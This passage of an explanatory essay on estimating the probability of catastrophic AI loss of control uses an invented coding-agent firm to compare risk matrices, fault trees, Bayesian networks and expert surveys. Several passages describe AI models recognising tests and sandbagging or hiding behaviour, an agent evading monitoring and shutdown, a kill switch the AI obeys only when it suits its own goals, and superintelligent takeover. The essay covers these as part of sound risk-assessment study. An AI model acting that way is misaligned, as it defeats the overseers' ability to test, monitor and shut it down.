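The opposite failure comes from the severity column. An assessor might decide that €1 trillion is too low, because loss of control could end in human extinction, and enter a figure a million times larger. Even the one-in-a-billion guess then gives an expected harm of €1 billion a year, 5,000 times that of the data breach, and the other rows no longer matter. Worse, anyone can win the argument over the safety budget by imagining a more severe harm, even in a scenario as implausible as the civilisation-ending spell-checker.

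The economist Martin Weitzman formalised this problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). The argument concerns the "tail" of a probability distribution, which covers the most extreme outcomes. Weitzman (2011) later compared how fast probabilities fall in the tail with how fast damages rise. Two invented cases show how much depends on which is faster. In both, a loss of €1 billion has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring each year.

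| Loss | Chance, if each tenfold larger loss is 100 times rarer | Expected harm | Chance, if each tenfold larger loss is 10 times rarer | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | €1 million | 1 in 1,000 | €1 million |
| €10 billion | 1 in 100,000 | €100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | €1 million |
| €100 billion | 1 in 10 million | €10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | €1 million |
| €1 trillion | 1 in 1 billion | €1,000 | 1 in 1 million | €1 million |

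In the first case, the total settles at about €1.11 million however many rows the analyst adds, and leaving out losses of €1 trillion or more would change it by about 0.1%. In the second case, every new row adds another €1 million, so the total depends on where the analyst stops. Both cases give losses of €1 billion the same probability, so an analyst with good data on losses of that size, but none on larger ones, could not tell which case applied.

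Weitzman argues that this kind of ignorance tends to produce "fat" tails, in which probability falls more slowly than exponentially. The analyst doesn't know how strongly the climate reacts to greenhouse gases, and past observations narrow the answer only loosely because they don't include the extremes. A forecast therefore has to average over all the plausible answers, including the worst ones, which fattens the tail. In the economic models Weitzman uses, each further loss of consumption does more harm the poorer people are, and this harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the tail is fat enough, the expected loss is infinite, and society should give up almost anything to reduce the danger. Economists call this result the dismal theorem.

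As an illustration, Weitzman puts the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5%, and above 20°C at about 1%, if governments tighten their policies only gradually. He calls these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". To get a finite answer, he places a very large but limited value on the survival of civilisation, much as economists place a value on preventing one death. The resulting policy advice depends heavily on that value and on extending the calculation to extremely unlikely outcomes.

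Nordhaus raised several objections, and the first is mathematical. Fat tails alone do not make the expected loss infinite. Let *c* be consumption, let the probability density near zero consumption be proportional to *c* to the power *k*, and let α measure how steeply losses hurt as people get poorer. A small *k* means a fat tail. In this simplified version of the theorem, expected welfare stays finite if and only if

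α < k + 2

The answer is finite when α is 2.5 and *k* is 1.5, but infinite when α is 3.5 and *k* is 1. Only one column of the invented table grows without limit, although both have fat tails in Weitzman's sense.

Nordhaus also finds the welfare assumption unrealistic. If an asteroid might wipe out all consumption and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion, Weitzman's assumption implies that society should pay no matter how small the chance is, even if it is one divided by a number with a million zeros. Societies tolerate tiny chances of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive, so Nordhaus suggests treating the worst outcome as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

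A third objection is that the theorem contains no policy. If nobody can stop the asteroid, knowing its size doesn't help anyone decide what to do. For the coding agent, the firm therefore has to judge both how great the danger is and how much a safeguard reduces it. Suppose better monitoring costs €500,000 a year and halves the chance of Harm C. By expected harm alone, it is worth buying if that chance is above one in a million. If the monitoring doesn't change the chance, the firm shouldn't buy it for Harm C, however probable that harm is.

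Finally, Nordhaus looked for evidence of tails fat enough for the theorem to apply and found none. Evidence from ancient climates puts a secure, though fairly high, upper limit on how far the temperature can respond, and past collapses in consumption were not extreme enough. AI has no comparable record. Extinction limits the number of people who can die, but the assessor must still make a value judgment about whether to count the people who would never be born.

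The infinite loss seems to result from the functions Weitzman chose, and Weitzman (2011) says he is "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the technicalities. The more modest claim still holds that when damages can grow about as fast as probabilities fall, an analyst cannot simply assume that a cut-off is harmless. Nordhaus agrees that tail events "are sometimes of extreme importance".

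### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix rather than exact figures. The matrix is a grid with likelihood bands along one side and severity bands along the other. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how the UK government's National Risk Register uses one to compare threats such as pandemics and cyberattacks.

Suppose the coding firm uses a five-by-five grid. It numbers the likelihood and severity bands from one to five and multiplies the two numbers. "Rare" means a chance below 0.1% a year, "unlikely" means 0.1% to 2%, "possible" 2% to 20%, "likely" 20% to 70%, and "almost certain" above 70%. A "minor" loss is between €10,000 and €1 million, a "major" one is between €10 million and €100 million, and anything larger is "catastrophic".

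| | Negligible (1) | Minor (2) | Moderate (3) | Major (4) | Catastrophic (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (5) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Likely (4) | 4 | **8: Harm A** | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Possible (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Unlikely (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 | **8: Harm B** | 10 |
| Rare (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | **5: Harm C** |

Harms A and B tie on 8 points, although B's expected harm is four times as large. Harm C scores 5 and ranks last under all three guesses, including the one that gives it an expected harm of €100 million. Its box has no minimum probability and no maximum severity, so a one-in-a-billion chance of losing €200 million, an expected loss of 20 cents a year, would get the same score.

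In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a risk matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different size and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Matrices perform worst when the severe events are also the rare ones, as is usually the case with catastrophic risks. Following the matrix can then be worse than choosing at random.

A firm can partly fix this by giving every severe harm a high rating regardless of its likelihood, but then it can't distinguish between severe harms. A better fix is to make each band ten times as wide as the last. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-level matrix for AI that other researchers have built from such bands. The assessor should add the two scores on this kind of scale, because adding exponents is the same as multiplying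 the underlying figures. Harm A gets about 4.7, Harm B about 5.3, and Harm C 3, 6 or 8 depending on the guess. The order matches the expected harms again, and the range of scores for Harm C shows that its rating depends on an unknown number, which the five-by-five grid had concealed.

### Frequency against number of deaths

Regulators of dangerous industries often use F/N diagrams, which are related to Kaplan and Garrick's curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least N people. Both scales go up in powers of ten, so an accident that happens once in 100 million years is still visible.

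Regulators then draw two limits on the diagram. They do not accept risks above the upper limit, and they regard those below the lower one as broadly acceptable. Between the limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means paying for further safety until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Britain's nuclear regulator sets the limits for a member of the public's risk of death at one in 10,000 and one in a million per plant each year.

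The slope of the line reflects how averse regulators are to catastrophe. If they cared only about the expected number of deaths, they would allow an accident ten times as deadly to be one-tenth as frequent. The Dutch nuclear limit, which Koessler and colleagues describe, is much stricter. It allows a yearly probability of one in 100,000 for accidents with ten deaths, one in ten million for those with 100 deaths, and one in a billion for those with 1,000 deaths. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes the limit 100 times lower, as in the first case of the table about Weitzman's race, so very large accidents cannot dominate the total expected deaths.

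A rule of this kind accounts for severity without multiplying it by probability to get a single figure. But regulators cannot simply extend it to extinction. Applied to the deaths of all eight billion people, the Dutch formula would require an annual probability below one in 10²², and no analyst could show that any AI system meets that limit. Regulators also disagree about much smaller disasters. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues found limits ranging from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion a year across industries and countries.

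### Numerical limits for AI

Koessler and colleagues want companies and regulators to set limits on how much risk from AI is acceptable. For example, a limit could be that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. When they wrote in June 2024, AI companies did not appear to have any such limits. The companies used risk tiers based on what a model can do, an approach that also appears in the EU Code of Practice.

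A numerical limit has clear advantages over a tier. It applies to the harm itself rather than to a capability, which is only a rough sign of harm. It can use the same unit for different dangers, so that a company doesn't spend heavily on one and neglect another that is just as serious. And a company that fixes its limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

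It can, however, produce a lower estimate. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies give each step of a scenario to a different assessor. One person might estimate the chance that a terrorist gets hold of a pathogen and another the chance that the terrorist then releases it, so that neither controls the final figure. Koessler and colleagues regard the unreliability of the estimates as the main weakness of the idea, so they recommend that companies use numerical limits to help choose their capability tiers, and rely mainly on the tiers when deciding whether to release a model. A company that crossed a numerical limit might have to inform its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

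Anyone who sets a limit must also define what it covers. Cyberattacks already happen without AI, so Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the increase that AI causes. An AI system that escapes human control is a new danger with no earlier level to subtract, so the limit would apply to the full risk. They also think the limit may have to cover harm anywhere in the world, which would include harm to the outsiders who suffer most of Harm C.

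They do not propose a figure. Most regulators seem to have copied their figures from other industries, and it is unclear which industry AI resembles. Shipping regulators did calculate a limit, using aviation to work out how much benefit people expect in return for the risk of one death. They measured benefit by company revenue, a measure that would miss much of what AI might contribute to science.

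Murray and colleagues have since built a method that produces results in the right form, such as a given percentage chance that AI-assisted cyberattacks cause more than a given amount of damage in a year. They argue that a number is easier to prove wrong than a word such as "significantly". If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the next year's losses stay flat, the prediction was wrong. This check works for cybercrime because there are losses to count every year, but a year without Harm C would fit all three guesses for it equally well.

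### Harms that are hard to count

The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, objects to the reliance on numbers itself. When regulators define risk as probability times measurable harm, they prioritize harms that are easy to count and can overlook the others. Numbers can also make political choices look technical. For example, American regulators used a factor of 100 to infer from animal experiments how much of a cancer-causing chemical people could safely eat. The factor looked scientific but rested largely on the regulators' intuition.

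Kaminski is mainly concerned with harms such as unfairness, whose severity is hard to measure, whereas the probability is what's hard to measure for loss of control. Firms can end up giving both kinds of harm less weight than a data breach, for which they have figures for both severity and probability. Kaminski cites an example from the law professor Daniel Farber, in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks on the ground that nobody could quantify the risk. Farber writes that ignoring what one can't quantify "is literally a recipe for disaster". Still, Kaminski grants that risk regulation is arguably well suited to preventing large catastrophes, provided that someone has anticipated them.

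The usual reply is that an assessor who leaves out probability still ranks the harms implicitly, because the firm has to divide one safety budget among them. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs, and Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already decide how much risk is acceptable whenever they release a model. In the coding agent example, the firm might give Harms B and C equal shares of its budget because each has one line in the catalogue. If a euro buys the same proportional reduction in either harm, the firm is acting as though their expected harms were equal, which in effect puts the chance of losing control at one in five million a year. If it spends nothing on Harm C, it has assumed a lower figure. Either way, it has not recorded the probability it assumed.

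The reply doesn't fully answer Kaminski, because writing a number down creates new dangers. Touzet and colleagues themselves warn that people give too much weight to figures, especially precise ones. If the assessor wrote "one in a million" next to Harm C, managers might soon forget that it was a guess. It would be more honest to give a range from one in a billion to one in 10,000, or to state the tipping point of one in five million. To rank Harm C against the data breach, the firm only needs some reason to think that the probability is above or below that point.

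## Estimating the probability of a failure that has never happened

The coding firm could test the agent, model how the disaster would unfold, or ask experts to find out whether the chance of Harm C is above or below one in five million a year. Each approach has produced figures for AI, but the figures for loss of control are based mostly on judgement.

### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose the firm gives the agent *n* test tasks and it never does anything dangerous. If the true chance of failure is *p* per task and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the firm can rule out any *p* that would make the record less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small *p* gives an upper bound of

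p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean tasks, the firm can say that the agent fails at most about once in 100 tasks. To support "one in a million", it needs about three million clean tasks. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that.

The firm's tipping point is a probability per year, while the tests measure failures per task. An agent that does 1,000 tasks a day does 365,000 a year, so to stay below the tipping point, its chance of failure per task would have to be below about one in 1.8 trillion. Supporting that figure would take about 5.5 trillion tests without a failure. Evidence from real use also accumulates slowly. If 10,000 organisations each used the agent for a year without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the probability would be three in 10,000 per organisation per year, which is three times the firm's highest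 guess.

The formula also assumes that each test is an independent, random sample of the conditions the agent will meet at work. Three million small variations on 100 tasks may provide little more evidence than 100 tests. If the agent would misbehave only after a month of continuous work, or only with access to real servers, a shorter or more restricted test would never reveal the problem, no matter how often the firm repeated the test.

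An AI model, unlike a valve, may fail at a different rate when it is being watched. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, where participants listed "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise a test as a test, among the weaknesses of test data. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, expect highly capable models to be able to "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, when developers test them for dangerous abilities. They add that researchers who found a worrying behaviour in a model have sometimes also found signs that the model was trying to conceal it.

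The calculated bound would be too low if the agent could recognise tests and behaved better in them. Suppose the agent behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and recognises 99% of them. Of three million clean tests, only the 30,000 it did not recognise would count, and the bound would rise from one in a million to one in 10,000. If the agent recognised every test, the tests would provide no bound. The firm would therefore need to know how often the agent recognises tests before it could calculate a bound from them.

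### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Testing cannot support very small probabilities, so a company may rely on an argument instead. It might reason that the agent cannot copy itself off the firm's servers, that staff review everything it does, and that the chance of Harm C is therefore one in a billion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that such a figure is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The argument may be flawed, so a reader should not simply adopt the figure.

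Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose the argument puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion, there is a one in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe if it does is also one in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analyst has made a mistake.

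The chance that an analysis contains a serious flaw may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many other papers have flaws that don't warrant retraction. People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill, about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

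To judge an argument's reliability, Ord and colleagues divide it into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. The chance that the argument is sound is the chance that the theory is adequate, times the chance that the model is adequate if the theory is, times the chance that the calculations are correct. For an asteroid, the theory is gravity, which physicists have tested for centuries. For the coding agent, the theory would have to explain how a trained network acquires its aims, and no theory of that has been tested comparably. If the firm gave the theory and the model a 90% chance each of being adequate, and the calculations a 99.9% chance of being correct, its argument would have a 19% chance of being unsound. If the chance of catastrophe were one in 1,000 when the argument is unsound, the overall chance would be at least about one in 5,200, however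 small the argument's own estimate.

Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, some people feared that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists published no odds for this, but one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there were a one in a million chance that the reasoning behind that figure was flawed, and a one in a million chance of disaster in that case, the total would be 10⁻¹², which is still tiny but 10²⁸ times the quoted figure.

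Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty tends to raise an estimate of one in a billion because almost any other value is higher, though they accept that in general it could lower a probability as easily as raise it. The correction hardly matters for common harms. It might move a 10% risk to 10.001%, so the coding firm can ignore it when assessing software bugs.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows P(X | not A) either. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total would be two in a billion, so the formula doesn't show that loss of control is likely. But a company that states a very small probability has also assumed something about its own reliability and about the danger if it is wrong, and it should disclose both assumptions.

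The company can reduce the problem with a second, independent argument. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the original example, that would lower the total to about two in a billion. But two analyses of an AI agent will often use the same test results and the same theory of how the agent works, so one mistake could undermine both.

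### Fault trees and event trees

A risk modeller divides a disaster into smaller events whose probabilities are easier to estimate, rather than guessing the probability of the whole disaster at once. The *Reactor Safety Study* did this for meltdowns.

In a simple invented fault tree for Harm C, three things must go wrong in the same year: the agent acts against its instructions (one in 1,000), the monitoring misses it (one in 100), and staff fail to shut it down in time (one in 100). The analyst multiplies these probabilities and gets one in ten million, which is below the firm's tipping point. The three events form what Touzet and colleagues call a "minimal cut set", the smallest combination of failures that is enough to cause the disaster. If there were also a second route, such as a thief stealing the model and removing its safeguards, either route would be enough. For two independent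 routes with probabilities *p* and *q*, the chance of at least one occurring is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

An event tree runs forwards from the agent acting against its instructions, instead of back from the disaster. It branches on whether the monitoring works and then on whether the shutdown works. The disaster gets the same probability as before, but the tree also shows the milder outcomes. In 99% of cases the monitoring catches the agent, and the firm has a minor incident that it can learn from.

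The product is only as accurate as the estimates for each step, and those estimates depend on one another. An agent skilled enough to evade the monitoring is probably also good at avoiding shutdown. If the shutdown fails half the time once the monitoring has failed, the probability of the disaster rises to one in 200,000 with the same safeguards. That is 50 times higher than before and well above the tipping point.

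In 2017, the risk analysts Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum used fault trees and event trees to study how a superintelligent AI might take over, according to *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023). Koessler and Schuett believe that trees may be too simple on their own, because an AI catastrophe would involve interacting technical, economic and political causes as well as failures of individual parts.

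### Risk assessment without component failure rates

A nuclear engineer can look up how often a certain kind of pump fails. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) gives two reasons why analysts cannot do the same for modern AI. First, a neural network does not divide neatly into parts whose failure rates an analyst could measure and combine. Second, an AI system may fail in ways its designers never considered, whereas a power station obeys fixed physical laws. The paper compares assessing AI risk to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

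The method keeps the general approach of probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear industry's term for this kind of analysis, but changes the inputs. The assessor starts with a structured list of the system's features rather than a list of well-known disasters. These features include the system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. The assessor then asks what harm each feature could enable, alone or in combination with others.

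Next, the assessor traces pathways forward from the features to the harms, and backward from the harms to the features that would make them possible. The assessor then places the likelihood and severity of each scenario in bands, with the top of each band typically ten times the bottom, and records the evidence and assumptions. A software workbook combines the results into a report card.

Wisakanto and colleagues suggest one formula that calculates likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they misuse it. Harm C may not involve a person misusing the capability, so the second probability would have to be the chance that the agent itself uses the capability against its owner's wishes.

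Bands show uncertainty better than single figures do, but the uncertainty grows when the assessor multiplies them. Suppose the firm puts the chance that the capability exists between 10% and 100%, the chance that the agent turns it against the firm between 0.01% and 1% a year, and the chance that catastrophic harm follows between 0.1% and 10%. Multiplying the lowest values gives an annual probability of one in 100 million, and multiplying the highest gives one in 1,000. The tipping point of one in five million lies inside that range, so the firm still doesn't know which harm to rank first.

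### Six steps from a benchmark to a damage estimate

Murray and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, aim for actual distributions of damage. They developed their six steps mainly on cyberattacks:

1. Choose the scenarios. Each combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The lists they suggest give 560 combinations, which they narrow down using past incidents and plausibility.
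2. Break each scenario into quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose indicators of what AI models can do, mainly scores on standard hacking exercises.
5. Ask experts how the quantities would change if attackers had a model that could solve exercises up to a given difficulty.
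6. Combine the estimates. A computer draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges and calculates the damage each time, which gives a spread of possible results.

In a hypothetical case, 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes €5 million in damage. The baseline damage is therefore €100 million a year. If an AI model raises the attempts to 15 per group and the success rate to 4%, the annual damage rises to €300 million, so the model adds €200 million a year.

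Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would notice bad inputs by giving a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, in a field with many past incidents. The full process can take experts up to a month of part-time work per model, so Murray and colleagues also tried using a language model in place of the experts.

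The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to a set of cyberattacks. It divides each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics that real attackers use.

Murray and colleagues intend the method to cover loss of control as well, but several steps would be difficult to apply. Step 2 counts human attackers, whereas in Harm C the AI agent itself may cause the damage. Step 3 has nothing to measure, because loss of control over AI can't happen in a world without AI, and they acknowledge that this step applies differently here. The scenarios they choose also lean towards those that have been common in the past. They think this may be acceptable for the next 12 months, but Harm C has never happened.

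Two further simplifications would make a catastrophe look less likely or less damaging. Murray and colleagues set the model's "leak" term to zero to keep their first version simple. That term covers routes to disaster that nobody has included, much like Kaplan and Garrick's category for "other" scenarios. They also acknowledge that the method probably underestimates the total when damage has a fat tail, and recommend modelling extreme outcomes separately. Both simplifications are reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, but for Harm C the missing routes and the extreme outcomes are most of the problem.

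### Bayesian networks

Murray and colleagues combine their estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each point represents an uncertain event and each arrow shows that one event affects the probability of another. The analyst specifies how likely each event is for every combination of its direct causes. The analyst can represent the skilled agent that evades both the monitoring and the shutdown by drawing an arrow from the agent's skill to each failure.

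The network can also update an estimate when evidence arrives. Suppose the firm initially puts the chance that the agent has a dangerous hidden aim at one in 1,000. It runs a test that a harmless agent passes 99% of the time, and the agent passes. If an agent with a hidden aim would pass only 1% of the time, the chance of a hidden aim falls to about one in 99,000. But if such an agent usually recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, the chance falls only to about one in 1,100. To use the network, the firm must state how easily a dangerous agent could pass, which a table of test scores leaves out.

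Jackson and colleagues describe another Bayesian network, which some of them built to estimate whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a limit that should trigger action, such as a pause in deployment or an audit. It includes defences as well as attacks. They note that a standard network cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to model attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other, and that the number of required estimates grows quickly. A yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and for loss of control, experts would have to supply nearly all of them.

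### Methods that leave out the number

Some researchers who study loss of control directly have turned away from calculating probabilities. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers numerical models, fault trees and event trees, and concludes that the problem needs different methods. It points out that cyber modellers can draw on a standard list of attack steps and decades of data about real attackers.

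The alternative is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which comes from safety engineering. The analyst maps who or what controls each part of a system, then looks for ways a control action could be missing, badly timed or ineffective. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) works through the example of a kill switch. The operators assume the AI system shares their goals, but it doesn't, and it obeys the switch only when doing so doesn't interfere with its own goals. This gives the coding firm something specific to investigate, but not how likely the failure is, so the firm still can't compare it with a data breach.

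| Method | What it produces | Where researchers have applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Fault trees and event trees | A structure for calculating the probability of a disaster | Takeover by a superintelligent AI, in 2017 |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Bands of likelihood and severity | Designed for general-purpose AI as a whole, with loss of human control among the hazards |
| Murray and colleagues | A range of yearly damage | Cyberattacks, with loss of control as an intended later use |
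| Bayesian network described by Jackson and colleagues | The chance that a threat has crossed a set limit | Cyberattacks |
| Systems-theoretic process analysis | Ways in which controls could fail, without probabilities | Loss of control |

The most developed numerical methods have thus been tested mainly on misuse, where people with familiar motives attack familiar targets. Good results there show that the arithmetic and the expert interviews can work, but they provide little evidence about whether the experts' estimates for Harm C would be accurate.

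### What the modellers have not settled

In their workshop report, Jackson and colleagues cover cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and only some forms of loss of control. They found no agreement on which type of model suits which risk. If two groups model the same scenario with different structures, their answers are hard even to compare.

Most current models also assume that their inputs are independent. Jackson and colleagues say this is rarely justified, because AI abilities tend to improve together. Correcting this is laborious because the number of pairs that might be related rises from ten in a model with five inputs to 45 in a model with ten. Adding detail can therefore make a model less reliable when data are scarce, and participants doubted that the extra complexity was always worth it.

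Modellers also don't know how much of the risk their scenarios cover. If they include only some of the ways to lose control, their total is a lower bound on the risk. That may be enough to compare safeguards, but it can't establish that a system is safe. Loss of control has no shared catalogue of attack steps like MITRE ATT&CK, and without past cases to draw on, modellers can't tell how many routes they have missed.

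The most fundamental problem is validating the risk models. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but models of catastrophic AI failure are meant to prevent the outcomes that would validate them. According to the report, a risk model never checked against outcomes "cannot be shown to be valid". Participants suggested that modellers vary each input to see how far the answer moves, or run experiments on single steps, such as how much an AI model helps novice hackers. These partial checks can expose a bad risk model, but they cannot confirm that the final probability for Harm C is right.

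Participants also disagreed about using language models in place of scarce human experts. Some results have been promising, but asking AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems is circular, particularly if a future model detects the purpose of the questions.

Jackson and colleagues nevertheless see value in building several imperfect models. Two models might give very different figures for Harm C but both show that better monitoring reduces it more than extra staff training does. The coding firm could choose the monitoring on that basis, though it would still not know how much to spend.

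### What 272 experts estimated

When data are missing, analysts often ask experts for estimates. The largest recent attempt for AI is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about.

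The study covered 24 risks over the five years to 2030. For each one, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant harm such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a future with "pragmatic", cost-effective measures.

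Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. With pragmatic measures, five remained above 10%, and all 24 were still at 5% or more.

The category closest to loss of control was AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which the study shortens to "AI misalignment". Its description includes systems that deceive people, seek power or spread copies of themselves. The panel gave it a 9% chance of catastrophe with pragmatic measures, 8 points lower than under business as usual, which implies a business-as-usual estimate of about 17%. A wider category, AI with "dangerous capabilities", scored highest at 21.5%, falling to 12% with measures, but it also covers people who misuse those capabilities.

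The wording makes a direct comparison with Harm C hard, because a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe without anyone permanently losing control of it. The panel's figure also leaves out smaller cases of what Stix and colleagues call bounded loss of control, which begins at $1.4 billion, far below the panel's $100 billion threshold.

Saeri and colleagues describe the results as summaries of expert belief, not measured frequencies, and there are reasons to think they are too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. In earlier research on long-range forecasts, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting did. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, though the tournaments defined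 catastrophe more strictly, in one case requiring 800 million deaths. However, the panel's estimates were within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms.

The scale may also have raised the figures. Even exposure to toxic content received at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, which suggests that some experts spread their points across all five boxes. Experts with 100 points to share out also could not easily give an answer such as one in a million. The ranking of the risks may therefore be more informative than the percentages, but misalignment was among the risks the experts disagreed about most.

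Even a perfect answer would not give the firm a figure for its empty cell, because it would cover the whole world. A 17% chance over five years is about 3.7% a year. If the danger came equally from 10,000 organisations, each would account for about one in 270,000 a year, and the firm should rank Harm C above the data breach. If it came equally from ten million, each would account for about one in 270 million a year, and the firm should rank Harm C below the data breach. A few developers with the most capable models probably account for much more of the danger than a typical user does, but nobody knows the proportions.

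### The dispute over calling it unlikely

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that if anyone creates superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) at the field's current level of understanding, "the most likely outcome is disaster". They reject the starting point of many assessments, which treat loss of control as a remote possibility worth discussing because of its severity. Their essay is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, but they write for themselves and not for the whole institute.

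They also argue that while protecting against 99% of random faults removes most of the danger, protecting 99% of the possible routes against a system that has become very good at finding weaknesses may work only 1% of the time, because the system will look for the unprotected route. On this view, multiplying small failure rates, as in the invented fault tree, makes the risk look smaller than it is.

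The claim that superintelligence would probably end in disaster is conditional on someone building it, which matters for any form that asks for a yearly probability. One assessor might accept the claim but put next year's risk below 1% because they see only a 1% chance that anyone builds superintelligence that year. Another might expect superintelligence within a few years but think that developers will learn to control it. Both would write down a similar number while disagreeing about what to do. An assessment should therefore state separately how likely someone is to build the dangerous system and how likely disaster is if they do.

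Collman and colleagues also want AI companies to estimate and publish the chance that they fail to anticipate a dangerous ability, fail to detect it, or have no adequate safeguard against it, and the risk that remains after all safeguards. They reviewed five companies' safety frameworks from 2023 to early 2025 and found that none provided for estimating probabilities, though some developers have since published ratings of their own. They would accept a guess as a starting point, because critics can examine it and the company can improve it.

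Others object that any such number lacks a basis, because there is no record of similar events, no way to check a model, and no agreement among experts. Several participants in the Delphi study questioned the scenario, arguing that AI systems have no goals of their own or that current designs make the danger implausible. On this view, "17%" and "one in a billion" are both opinions presented as measurements, and a company or government that acts on them may neglect harms for which there is evidence.

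*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers this objection by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. The engineers who had warned NASA about the danger also lacked large statistical trials. According to the essay, probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and disputed, and analysts have to get them from expert judgement. When a choice is unavoidable, doing nothing is one of the options, and it also carries risks.

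The essay also considers whether this reasoning would let anyone block anything by claiming a big enough disaster, as in the earlier example of a spell-checker that ends civilisation. It replies that the probabilities claimed for AI disasters are "very far from tiny". That reply relies on the estimates whose basis is in dispute, so it won't persuade someone who rejects them.

The sceptics are right that no current method can establish a probability for Harm C. But the lack of evidence also undermines a low estimate. A clean test record cannot support one in five million, and a theoretical argument for that figure would need a well-tested theory of how AI systems behave. A firm that describes the danger as "very unlikely" is also making an estimate, and should have to show where it came from. If the firm refuses to give a probability, it needs some other basis for deciding whether to deploy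 the agent.

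## Describing the worst case when its probability is unknown

An assessor who cannot defend any probability for Harm C can still describe how bad it could be. Some official assessments are based on such descriptions, which the United States required for several years.

### Six levels of analysis

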